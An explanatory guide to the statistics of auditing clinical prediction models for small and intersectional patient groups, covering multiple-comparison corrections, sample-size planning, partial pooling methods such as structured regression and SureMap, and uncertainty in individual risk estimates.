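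The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. The auditor orders the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/26, the next with 2 × 0.05/26, and so on. The auditor flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni flags one group and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four.

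If a flag only leads someone to look more closely at the group, a few false alarms do little harm and Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice. Bonferroni makes more sense if a flag would lead the hospital to withdraw the model. In either case, the auditor should choose the groups in advance and report how many tests they ran, because readers can't judge one alarming result without knowing how many other results were unremarkable.

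The worst-looking group in an audit is often a small one. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 80% in all 26 groups, 13 with 1,000 events each and 13 with 30. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points in the large groups and 7.3 in the small ones. On average, the lowest measured sensitivity will be about 78% among the large groups and 68% among the small ones. The best-looking group will usually be small too. A hospital that ranks groups by measured sensitivity and investigates the bottom three will therefore spend much of its time investigating chance variation.

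A large breast screening study shows how hard such results are to interpret. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google model on mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They compared the usual two human readers with one human reader plus the model. In both cases, pairs of specialists settled disagreements. Of the women, 723 had cancer, including those whose cancer was found later, up to the next screening round.

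The team compared the two arrangements in 29 subgroups, 25 of which had fewer than 300 women with cancer. Sensitivity with the model was lower by 5.7 points for women scanned on Siemens machines and by 6.0 points for women with no recorded ethnicity. These groups had only 35 and 83 women with cancer, so the differences amount to two and five fewer cancers detected. Both intervals included zero, and the team did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

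The Siemens result still deserves a follow-up. Only 0.9% of the images used to train the model came from Siemens machines, and the model had also done worse on images from those machines before the specialists settled disagreements. Two missed cancers are weak evidence, but having so few Siemens training images makes a real problem more plausible. There is no similar explanation for the result among women with no recorded ethnicity.

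The study was also too small to give precise results for detailed ethnic groups. It included 6,264 Asian women, and if cancer was as common among them as among the other women, about 99 had it. Dividing those 99 equally among the five Asian groups in the UK census would leave about 20 in each, giving a margin of error of 22 percentage points.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

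When a group is small, an audit will usually find no significant difference, whether or not one exists. MOTOR, a model that predicts when patients will develop various diseases, is an example. In *MOTOR*, Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2023) trained the model on the health records of up to 55 million patients. They compared it with a random survival forest, the strongest older method they tested, in each racial and ethnic group. They measured performance with a C statistic, as in the PREVENT studies.

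| Group | MOTOR | Older method | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.850 | 0.788 | 0.062 (0.054 to 0.070) |
| African American | 0.834 | 0.761 | 0.073 (0.006 to 0.132) |
| Pacific Islander, including Native Hawaiian | 0.914 | 0.841 | 0.073 (−0.044 to 0.154) |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.787 | 0.810 | −0.022 (−0.209 to 0.171) |

MOTOR did better than the older method in every group except American Indian or Alaska Native patients, where Steinberg and colleagues noted that the difference was within the margin of error. But the interval for these patients is so wide that MOTOR could be far worse or far better than the older method. It is about 24 times as wide as the interval for White patients. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the data for White patients contain roughly 560 times as much information.

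The estimated improvement from MOTOR is 0.073 for both African American and Pacific Islander patients, but it is statistically significant only for African American patients. A reader who looked only for significance might conclude that MOTOR helps African American patients but not Pacific Islander patients, when the data give no reason to think that the benefits differ.

These intervals compare two models in the same patients, so they don't show whether MOTOR works as well for American Indian patients as for White patients. Its C statistic was 0.787 for American Indian patients and 0.850 for White patients, and an auditor would need a separate interval for that gap. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledged in the model's documentation that they could only poorly validate its performance for American Indian and Native Hawaiian patients.

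To show that a model works about equally well for a group, an auditor has to choose the largest acceptable shortfall in advance and then check whether the interval rules out a larger one. Statisticians call this a noninferiority test. Warren and colleagues set the limit at 5 points. Overall, sensitivity was 1.2 points higher with the model than with two human readers (interval −0.7 to 3.2), so the model passed. For Siemens machines, the interval went down to −14.3, so the model did not pass, even though the difference wasn't significant.

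Suppose sensitivity is 80% in two groups of equal size. To have an 80% chance of showing in such a test that sensitivity in one group is no more than 5 points worse, an auditor needs about 1,000 events in each group, or 16,700 visits per group at a 6% event rate. The calculation is the same as before, with 0.8 × 0.2 for both groups and 0.05 as the gap. With 46 events among Korean patients, the model could reliably pass only if the hospital accepted a shortfall of about 17 points, even if the model worked equally well for both groups and the comparison group were very large.

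### Current guidance on sample size

The 2024 guidance by Riley and colleagues is for studies that test an existing model on new patients. Older rules of thumb called for at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve, which plots observed risk against predicted risk. Under the guidance, these rules are only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions vary.

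Instead, researchers choose a target width for the confidence interval of each measure and calculate the sample size that each one requires. They then use the largest. For a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, which happened to about 43% of them, the requirements were:

| Measure | Target interval width | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
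| Net benefit at a 30% risk threshold | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |
| Ratio of observed to predicted events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious. Estimating it required more than twice as many patients as any other measure. To show how study size affects results in practice, the team simulated many studies of a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 events, the observed risk at a given prediction typically varied by 20 to 25 percentage points between studies. It varied by 5 to 15 points with 408 events and by 5 to 10 with 918. The team considered the improvement from 408 to 918 events too small to justify more than doubling the size of the study.

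The guidance is for whole studies, but an auditor can apply the same calculations to each group. With an AUROC of 0.80 and a 6% event rate, the auditor needs about 80 events, or 1,340 visits, to get the recommended interval width of 0.1. Korean patients in Boston had just over half that many.

Narrow groups can need more patients than broad ones for the same precision. Riley and colleagues found that estimating the calibration slope takes a larger sample when the predicted risks are closer together. Patients in a narrow group, such as women aged 65 to 74 with the same insurance, are likely to have more similar risks than patients overall. The figure of 408 events from the covid-19 example could therefore be too low for such a group.

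Missing data increase the number of patients needed. An auditor who expects to lose 45% of patients, as Yan and colleagues did, needs to start with 1.8 times as many, and should check whether some groups lose more than others.

Researchers don't often make these calculations. A review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility of AI-based prediction* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2025), reports that most AI studies don't justify their sample size and that many use datasets too small to train or evaluate a clinical model. It adds that sample size is relevant to at least three of the ten principles for good machine learning practice that US, UK and Canadian regulators have agreed on. Another review, *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2025), found gaps in how researchers handle uncertainty and intersectional groups.

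Validation studies also rarely report results by group. Of the 545 that Walston and colleagues reviewed, 77 gave both the number of patients and the model's performance for groups defined by sex, age or race, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group.

Without those results, an overall figure gives little information about a small group. If a product's overall sensitivity is 84% and women make up 47% of the patients with the disease, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. If a group makes up 14% of those patients, the product could miss every case in that group and still have an overall sensitivity of 85%. Walston and colleagues calculated these limits by assuming that all the missed cases belong to one group, which is unlikely but consistent with the overall figures.

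### Bayesian calculations

The standard calculations require a single guess at the model's performance, which is what the audit is meant to measure. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the guess with a range of plausible values, each weighted by how likely it is given earlier studies. A computer repeatedly draws a value from this range, simulates an audit of a given size and records the width of the resulting interval.

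This lets the auditor require an interval narrow enough in, say, 90% of the simulated audits, instead of only on average. The difference is important for small groups, where the number of events varies a lot by chance. An auditor needs 81 events to estimate a sensitivity of 70% with a margin of 10 points. A sample of 1,350 visits with a 6% event rate contains 81 on average, but almost half the time it contains fewer. To have a 90% chance of reaching 81, the auditor needs about 1,550 visits, and more if the event rate or the sensitivity is uncertain.

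Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that researchers can set such targets for minority groups as well as for the whole sample. For example, a hospital could require a 90% chance that the interval for AUROC is no wider than 0.1 in every group it plans to report.

They also describe a different approach, valuing an audit by how much it would improve decisions. If a hospital would use the model for a group at any plausible level of performance, a more precise estimate won't change that decision. In their covid-19 example, this approach required considerably smaller samples than precise calibration did.

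One version of this approach could put small groups at a disadvantage. It multiplies the expected benefit per decision by the number of future decisions, then subtracts the cost of collecting the data. If a hospital expects to use the model for 100,000 White patients and 1,000 Korean patients, the same improvement per patient counts 100 times as much for the White group. Under this rule, the hospital would collect less data on Korean patients because there are fewer of them. A hospital that wants to protect small groups should instead set a precision target for each group.

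### How costs grow with the number of groups

Adding groups increases the data needed mainly because each group needs its own events. Suppose an auditor compares each group with all the others, looks for a 10-point gap and applies a Bonferroni correction. With 26 equal groups, the auditor needs about 330 events per group, or 8,500 in total. With the 624 combinations of ethnicity, sex, age and insurance, the auditor needs about 480 per group, or 300,000 in total. At a 6% event rate, that is 5 million visits. The stricter correction less than doubles the events needed per group, so most of the increase in the total comes from the number of groups.

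Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model performs equally well for every group or whether its performance for at least one group differs from the average by some amount ε. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that any test that reliably tells these apart needs a number of patients proportional to |G|/ε², where |G| is the number of groups.

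The proof covers groups of equal size and measures such as the false positive rate, and the same reasoning applies to sensitivity if we count events. For a 10-point gap and a 1% chance of error, the formula gives a minimum of about 850 events for 26 groups and 20,400 for 624. The Boston dataset had about 25,000 events, which would barely exceed the minimum for 624 groups even if they were spread evenly. A practical test would need more than the minimum.

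Testing many groups with much less data requires accepting a weaker guarantee. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose one based on conditional value-at-risk, which in finance means the average loss in the worst cases. The auditor measures the average gap among the worst-off share of groups, such as the worst quarter, instead of the largest gap in any group.

The test estimates how much performance varies between groups rather than the performance of each group, much like the noise-corrected variance of Lum and colleagues, and signals a problem if the variance passes a threshold. For this, the auditor needs pairs of patients from the same group, which can be found even when there are fewer patients than groups. If 250 patients are spread at random over 624 groups, about 50 pairs of patients share a group. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patients, so the required sample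 grows only with the square root of the number of groups.

The auditor can reduce the required sample further by picking groups at random and recruiting several patients from each. The sample size then doesn't depend on the number of groups, but the hospital must be able to find patients from any group the auditor picks.

These savings are limited in practice because the required sample also depends on 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², so small gaps take far more patients to detect. For a 10-point gap and the worst quarter of groups, and ignoring constants that the proofs don't specify, recruiting by group needs fewer patients than the ordinary test only when there are more than about 1,600 groups, so it wouldn't help an auditor with 26 ethnic groups.

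The weaker guarantee can also miss failures that fine categories are meant to reveal. Suppose there are 100 groups of equal size, and a model's sensitivity is 30 points lower in one than in the rest. The largest gap is about 30 points, but the average gap in the worst quarter is only about 1.5 points, so the test would probably find nothing. The test works better when a model does badly for many groups at once, but it still doesn't identify them.

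## Decide whether to split, merge or partly pool small groups

When a group is too small for a precise result, an auditor can still report it separately, merge it with a larger group, or combine its result with those of other groups. The best choice depends on the group's size and how much it differs from the others.

### When splitting beats merging

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate a rate in a small group, such as the share of patients who die or the share of deaths that a model predicts. An estimate from the small group alone is right on average but may be far off by chance. Merging the group with a larger one reduces this chance variation, called variance, but adds a systematic error, called bias, by pulling the estimate towards the larger group's rate. A common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. It equals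 the variance plus the square of the bias, as Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) explain in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*.

Let the small group have *n*₁ patients and the larger group *n*₂. Let δ be the true difference between their rates, and let *V* be the variance of one patient's result, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a rate *p*. If *V* is about the same in both groups, the mean squared errors for the small group are

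split: *V*/*n*₁

merged: *V*/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) + δ² × [*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)]²

Comparing the two shows that splitting has the lower error when

δ² > *V*/*n*₁ + *V*/*n*₂

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the estimated difference, so an auditor should split the groups when the true difference between them is larger than the standard error.

For example, suppose about 10% of patients die, and one group has 100 patients and the other 900. The smaller group should have its own estimate only if its death rate differs from the larger group's by more than about 3.2 percentage points. With 1,000 and 9,000 patients, the threshold is about 1 point. The next table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) for the groups of 100 and 900, in percentage points.

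| True difference | Small group, split | Small group, merged | Large group, split | Large group, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The threshold is the same for both groups, but merging them wrongly harms the small group's estimate much more. An auditor who looks only at the average error over all patients would hardly notice this harm.

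The same formula works for sensitivity, with the number of events in place of the number of patients. In the Boston data, Korean patients would have about 46 events and other Asian patients about 1,053. If sensitivity is around 70%, Korean patients should have a separate estimate when their true sensitivity differs from that of other Asian patients by more than about 7 points.

But the auditor sees only the measured difference, which sampling error tends to exaggerate. On average, the square of the measured difference equals the square of the true difference plus the square of the standard error. A fairer cutoff for the measured difference is therefore √2 (about 1.4) standard errors, which is 4.5 points for the groups of 100 and 900.

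Many analysts merge groups whenever a test finds no significant difference, which sets the cutoff at 1.96 standard errors, or 6.2 points. This rule merges groups too often. If the true difference were two standard errors, splitting would clearly be better, but an auditor using the significance test would merge about half the time. With the lower cutoff, the auditor would merge about 28% of the time. Squared error also counts overestimates and underestimates equally, so a hospital that worries more about missing a problem than about a false alarm has reason to set the cutoff lower still.

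### Partial pooling

An auditor doesn't have to choose between a group's own result and the merged one. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

pooled estimate = *w* × group's own result + (1 − *w*) × overall result

*w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the group's own result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values across groups. A large group has a small σ, so its estimate stays close to its own result. A small group's estimate moves most of the way to the overall result, unless the groups are known to differ a lot.

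Suppose 47 patients in one group die and a model flagged 28 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. Its sensitivity across all groups is 70%. At 70%, the standard error for 47 deaths is 6.7 points. If the standard deviation between groups is 5 points, the group's own result gets a weight of 5²/(5² + 6.7²), or about 36%. The pooled estimate is then 0.36 × 60% + 0.64 × 70%, or about 66%.

The calculation has the same effect as adding 84 imaginary events, 70% of them flagged, to the group's 47 real ones. The 84 is *V*/τ², or 0.21/0.0025. A group's own data would get 6% of the weight if it had five events and 92% if it had 1,000. If the assumed spread is right, the typical error for the group with 47 events falls from 6.7 to 4.0 points, as if it had 131 events.

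An auditor can estimate the spread by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance between groups, as Lum and colleagues do to correct for noise. Herlihy and colleagues use a version that gives larger groups more weight. With only five or six groups, the estimate is very imprecise and can be zero even when the groups differ. The formula would then give every group the overall figure.

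Partial pooling tends to work well when groups are small. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* compared several methods for estimating how common a yes-or-no health outcome is in 192 simulated intersectional groups. In small samples, such as 5,000 people (about 26 per group), estimating each group separately did poorly, and a multilevel model, which partly pools the groups, did best. In large samples, most of the methods that allowed for combinations of traits were accurate, so the choice of method mattered less.

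Statisticians also use partial pooling to estimate how well a treatment works in subgroups of a clinical trial. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites regulatory guidance that proposes such methods. It also cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that partially pooled estimates can predict results better than standard ones. Identical trials are a useful test because they check the estimates against new patients instead of a simulation.

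### Structured regression

Simple partial pooling moves every group's estimate towards the same overall average. But an auditor with data on only six Hispanic women over 80 may also have data on hundreds of other women over 80 and hundreds of other Hispanic patients, whose results could be a better guide than that average.

Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression to the groups' measured results. It has a term for each race, age band and gender, and another for each combination of the three. It can also include averages of clinical features, such as how often a group's patients were in hospital the year before. A penalty shrinks the terms towards zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the regression returns each group's own result, while a very large penalty makes it return a single figure for everyone. The team chose the penalty's size by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting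 the regression to part of the data and testing it on the rest.

They tested the method on records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. They trained a model on a quarter of the records to predict readmission within 30 days, and treated its performance on the other 73,988 admissions as its true performance. Then they repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 and tried to estimate the true performance for each of 32 groups. Eight of the groups had fewer than 10 patients in the sample, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

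Structured regression was much more accurate than separate estimates, especially in groups with 25 patients or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. An auditor would need about 56% more patients to narrow an interval by 20% without pooling. The gain from pooling is useful but far smaller than a group of six would need.

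Two simpler methods of partial pooling were about as accurate as structured regression. The main advantages of structured regression are that it can use clinical features and has established ways to calculate confidence intervals. A competing method produced even narrower intervals, but they too often excluded the true value.

The regression can also help an auditor check whether a problem is specific to a combination of traits. Herlihy and colleagues compared regressions with and without combination terms on 4,282 recordings that five commercial speech recognition systems had transcribed. When they treated every recording as independent, the combination of race and gender mattered beyond the separate effects of each. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and when the team averaged each speaker's results first, the evidence for a combined effect disappeared. Hospitals face the same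 problem when patients make several visits, because records from the same patient aren't independent.

### SureMap

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea. It treats each group's true result as the sum of an effect shared by everyone, an effect of the group's sex, an effect of its age band, and an effect of that combination of sex and age. For example, results for women under 25 inform the estimate for women over 64 through the effect of sex, and results for men over 64 inform it through the effect of age. The method estimates from the data how large each kind of effect tends to be, which determines how strongly it pools the groups. It makes these estimates using a formula that estimates the error directly, so the auditor doesn't have to set aside scarce data for tuning.

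On the diabetes records and a census dataset, SureMap was more accurate than all the methods the team compared it with, including structured regression. Small groups gained the most. On speech data, it did about as well as a simpler pooling method. Most of the benefit came from the shared and single-trait effects, and adding effects for pairs of traits didn't help. The team excluded groups with fewer than 40 records from the scoring because those groups' true results were too uncertain, so the tests don't show how well SureMap works for the rarest groups.

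Khodak and colleagues also designed a version for organisations that use the same model. Each shares only its groups' results and sizes, and a measure of how much individual results vary. In one test, they trained a model on census data from California and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, using results from elsewhere roughly halved the error in a typical state compared with separate estimates, but increased it in two. On 20 speech tasks, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

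Hospitals that buy the same model could do this without exchanging patient records, but they would need to check that it performs similarly at each site. The PREVENT equations, for example, performed worst for different Asian groups in Northern and Southern California, so northern results could have misled a small southern hospital.

A recent study outside medicine shows that the gain from pooling depends on the information available. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) estimates a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. Separate estimates had a typical error of 8.2 points, and pooling towards the overall average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when the researchers also used earlier models' success on the same questions and pooled related types of task more strongly.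 With less informative data from a single earlier model, it fell only to about 7 points.

When the true differences between groups are much larger than their sampling errors, the weight *w* is close to 1 and simple pooling hardly changes the estimates. Partial pooling therefore improves estimates most when there are few real differences between groups.

### Small groups whose treatment changes the outcome

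Small groups become even harder to assess when doctors act on a model's predictions. If the model flags a patient and treatment prevents their death, the records appear to show a false alarm. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) therefore estimates a counterfactual false negative rate. Of the patients who would have had the outcome without treatment, this is the share the model did not flag.

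An earlier method uses only untreated patients in the group who had the outcome, and gives more weight to those who were likely to be treated. In a small group, this can leave a handful of people. Wastvedt and colleagues instead start with the rate for all patients and adjust it:

group's rate = overall rate × (group's share of missed patients)/(group's share of all patients with the outcome)

Both shares count patients who would have the outcome without treatment. For example, if a model misses 30% of these patients, and a group makes up 6% of those missed but only 4% of the total, the group's false negative rate is 30% × 6/4, or 45%.

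The team estimates these shares with risk models fitted to patients from every group, so each estimate draws on many more people. The method assumes that group membership doesn't help predict the outcome once the models account for recorded traits such as other illnesses and medicines. That assumption would be false if, for instance, the same blood pressure led to more strokes in one group. The estimates held up in simulations where the assumption was false, but a hospital can't easily check whether they would hold up in its own data.

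Wastvedt and colleagues' method can also use external records that contain neither predictions nor outcomes. These records help estimate how likely a patient with given traits is to belong to each group. They are weighted by how well they predict group membership among the patients in the audit.

The team tried this on a model that a health system in the US Midwest used to decide which covid-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. They had 3,649 patients for the audit and 8,449 in the external records. An earlier analysis had grouped together everyone who was neither White nor Black, which the team considered of little use. The new method let them report separate results for Hispanic, Asian and American Indian patients, but they still had to count 14 Pacific Islander patients as Asian.

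The new intervals were much narrower for Black patients, even though only 11 of them were recorded false negatives, and slightly narrower for White patients. For American Indian patients, a group of about 55, the earlier method gave a miss rate of 100% and couldn't produce an interval. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%. The external records had a weight of only 0.004 out of 1, so the improvement for Black patients came from using the audit data more fully, not from the extra 8,449 patients.

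### How pooling can hide harm

Pooling improves most estimates by moving unusual results closer to the average. This can hide groups for which the model works unusually badly, which an audit is partly meant to find.

Suppose again that a group has 47 events, the overall sensitivity is 70% and the assumed spread is 5 points. If the group's true sensitivity is 50%, its partly pooled estimate will average about 63%, so a shortfall of 20 points will look like one of about 7. The typical error of the partly pooled estimate is about 13 points, compared with 7 for the group's own result.

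In this example, pooling makes the estimate more accurate only for groups whose true sensitivity is within about 10 points of the average. If the spread is 5 points and the groups follow a normal distribution, about 95% of groups are within that range, and the other 5% are the ones that most need attention.

The effect is stronger in the smallest groups. In Noman and colleagues' audit, sensitivity was 40% for Black women with "other" insurance (two of five deaths) and 80.5% for all Black patients. Pooling the two, again assuming a spread of 5 points between groups, gives about 78%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 87%. In this estimate, 93% of the weight is on the figure for all Black patients. The interval is narrow for a group with five deaths mainly because the auditor assumed that groups differ little.

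There is good reason to doubt a figure of 40% from five deaths, but 78% is not evidence that the model works well for these women. *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* likewise explains that when intersectional groups have too few observations, their estimates move towards the overall average by construction and provide little information about the group. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap is biased towards "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is.

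Pooling through shared traits can also hide problems that occur only in combinations of traits. In the earlier fairness gerrymandering example, the true rates were 30% or 70%, but a regression with only single-trait terms would estimate 50% for all four combinations of sex and skin tone, no matter how much data was available. Structured regression and SureMap include combination terms that can correct this, but they shrink those terms heavily in small groups.

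A related problem can arise before the audit, because developers often limit overfitting with regularisation, which penalises complex models. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), regularisation improves predictions on average by merging small subgroups into larger ones, but discards information about the people whose predictions are most at risk. If the auditor also pools the results, both the model and the audit will favour patterns found in larger groups.

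### Checks on a pooled estimate

An auditor should publish each group's own result beside its pooled estimate, with an interval for each, the number of events and the weight the pooled estimate gives to the group's own data. Adu Bonsu uses pooling only as a secondary analysis for small subgroups. When a group's own result and its pooled estimate are far apart, as with 40% and 78%, the auditor should collect more data or review the missed cases before drawing a conclusion.

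The assumed spread also needs testing. This table repeats the calculation for the group in which 28 of 47 deaths were flagged, using an overall sensitivity of 70%.

| Assumed spread between groups | Weight on the group's own result | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8% | 69% | 65% to 73% |
| 5 points | 36% | 66% | 59% to 74% |
| 10 points | 69% | 63% | 52% to 74% |
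| 15 points | 83% | 62% | 50% to 74% |
| No pooling | 100% | 60% | 47% to 73% |

If the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 65%, the group's estimate passes with an assumed spread of 5 points and fails with 10. Because the result depends on this assumption, the auditor should report that the data are not enough to determine whether the group meets the requirement. The assumption barely changes the upper end of the interval but greatly changes the lower end, so a hospital concerned about harm should pay most attention to the lower end calculated with a large assumed spread.

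Which groups the auditor pools can matter as much. Suppose the group in the table is Korean, and sensitivity is 62% for other Asian patients and 70% for all patients. With the same 36% weight, pooling with other Asian patients gives about 61%, and pooling with everyone gives about 66%. The auditor should pool groups when there is a reason to expect similar results for them. If a model relies on what patients tell a nurse, for example, Korean patients with limited English may have more in common with Vietnamese patients with limited English than with Korean patients who speak English fluently. The auditor should choose the pool before seeing the results, to avoid picking the one that makes the model look best.

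Some methods pool data more heavily when groups appear more similar. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) proposes one for school test results and applies it to 234 groups of students, ranging in size from 2 to more than 30,000. Such a method can reduce pooling when a large group is clearly different, but two students provide almost no evidence of whether their group resembles the others.

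Kawano and colleagues offer a way to choose between separate and pooled estimates. They randomly divide each group's data into five parts, calculate the estimates from four parts, and compare the estimates with the group's own result in the fifth. They then correct for the sampling error in that result, because otherwise the method would greatly overstate the estimates' error. When they tested the method on a sample of 6,837 user ratings of chatbot responses in 63 groups, it ranked seven ways of estimating the groups' average ratings in the same order as their true errors.

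Their ranking weighted each group by its size. If a hospital did the same, a method could rank first while doing badly for the smallest groups. Equal weights would prevent large groups from dominating the score, but the score would still be an average, so a method that improves 25 estimates could rank first even if it hides a serious problem in the 26th.

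## Decide whether the model's predictions should use group membership

Pooling changes an auditor's estimate of how well a model works, but not the model's predictions. Developers face a similar choice when they build the model. They can leave out group membership, so that all patients share one set of weights, or use it in one of several ways that all need more data from the smallest groups.

### What each option costs in data

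Suppose a model estimates risk from nine predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and the records distinguish six ethnic categories. If the developers leave ethnicity out, patients with the same measurements get the same estimate. If they add it as a predictor, each category raises or lowers the estimate by its own amount, but the other predictors keep the same weights for everyone. They can also let the weight of every predictor vary by category, or train a separate model for each category.

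Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, calculate minimum training sizes for a model of this kind, which predicts acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) in intensive care. With nine predictors, the minimum is 511 patients. Adding ethnicity raises it to 795, because the six categories need five more parameters (one category serves as the reference). Both figures come to about 57 patients per parameter, the ratio used in the third row below.

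| Approach | Parameters | Minimum number of training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Leave ethnicity out | 9 | 511 |
| Add ethnicity as a predictor | 14 | 795 |
| Let every predictor's effect vary by ethnicity | 59 | about 3,350 |
| Train six separate models | 9 in each | 511 in each group |

The dataset had 20,413 patients, of whom 508 (about 2.5%) were Asian. At that proportion, a separate model for Asian patients would need data from about 20,500 patients in total, so even this large dataset falls just short.

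The figure of 3,350 is too low. In an ordinary logistic regression, letting every effect vary by ethnicity gives the same predictions as training separate models, so each group's weights are still estimated only from that group's patients. With a dataset of 3,350, the model would have to estimate nine weights and a baseline risk for Asian patients from about 83 people, 14 of them with kidney injury.

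Developers can also let just one or two effects vary by group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, the model that includes race has one term for being Black and another that lets the effect of family history differ for Black participants. If doctors record family history less completely for Black patients, a blank entry is weaker evidence of low risk for them, and one extra parameter can account for this.

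Adding ethnicity as a simple predictor raises or lowers the predictions for everyone in a group together. This can correct the group's calibration, but it improves AUROC within the group very little, because the patients stay in nearly the same order.

### How training size limits the precision of one patient's risk

The minimum sizes above are meant to limit overfitting and give a precise average risk. They don't guarantee a precise estimate for an individual. Riley and colleagues therefore derive a formula for the uncertainty of one patient's estimate. It uses log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the patient's risk:

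variance of the estimated log odds = (1/*n*) × **x** **I**⁻¹ **x**′

Here *n* is the number of training patients and **x** is the list of this patient's predictor values. **I** is a matrix describing how much information an average training patient provides about each parameter. If few training patients are Asian, **I** holds little information about the effect of being Asian, and the variance is large for every Asian patient. The 95% interval is the log odds plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, with both ends converted back to risks.

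In a model that uses only ethnicity, the variance for a group is 1/(*n* × *s* × *p*(1 − *p*)), where *s* is the group's share of the training patients. Of 795 patients, about 575 would be White and 20 Asian. If the true risk is 17% in both groups, the interval runs from 14% to 20% for White patients and from 6% to 40% for Asian patients.

Riley and colleagues applied the full formula to the kidney-injury data. When the model left out ethnicity and had 511 training patients, the average interval width was 0.17 (17 percentage points) for both White and Asian patients. When it included ethnicity and had 795 training patients, the average width was 0.13 for White patients, 0.24 for Black patients, 0.29 for Hispanic patients and 0.35 for Asian patients. If doctors monitored patients more closely above a 10% risk, the average chance of an estimate falling on the wrong side of that threshold would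 be 10% for White patients and 19% for Asian patients.

The drop from 0.17 to 0.13 for White patients is almost entirely due to the larger sample. Interval width usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 795 patients, a model without ethnicity would have given both groups an average width of about 0.14. Adding ethnicity therefore made little difference to White patients' intervals but more than doubled the width of Asian patients' intervals. With all 20,413 patients, the Asian width would fall to about 0.07.

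These are planning figures, not findings about ethnicity and kidney injury. The team assumed that all predictors had equal weight and that every other ethnic category had a higher risk than White patients. The assumed higher risk explains part of the difference in interval width, because an interval of the same size in log odds covers more percentage points at a risk of 30% than at 10%.

How narrow an interval needs to be depends on the decision. In another example, Riley and colleagues considered a model of foot ulcers in people with diabetes, which needed a minimum sample of 453 patients. About 2% of patients have all three of the model's risk factors. With the minimum sample, their predicted risk of 49% would have an interval from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every patient's interval to ten percentage points would take 9,126 patients. But doctors would offer preventive treatment above a risk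 of about 6%, and the whole interval is well above that, so the extra data would not change these patients' care.

### Why equal intervals don't mean equal accuracy

The width of the interval measures only how much an estimate would vary if the developers trained the same model on other patients. It doesn't measure how far the estimate is from the truth for a particular group. So the two widths of 0.17 don't show that a model without ethnicity works equally well for White and Asian patients.

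Suppose that, among patients with the same nine measurements, 25% of Asian patients and 15% of all others develop kidney injury. A model that doesn't use ethnicity predicts a risk of about 15% for all of them, because so few of the training patients are Asian. With 20,413 training patients, the uncertainty interval around that prediction might run from 14% to 17%. The interval is equally narrow for everyone, but it excludes the Asian patients' true risk of 25%. More data would narrow the interval, but the prediction would still be wrong for Asian patients.

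Riley and colleagues state that their intervals cover only the uncertainty from fitting the chosen model. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) separates this uncertainty from uncertainty about the type of model, the data and the training population. It gave each patient 100 estimates from models that differed only in their training sample, and 33 from models of different types. A patient's estimate can therefore be stable across training samples and still depend heavily on the developers' other choices.

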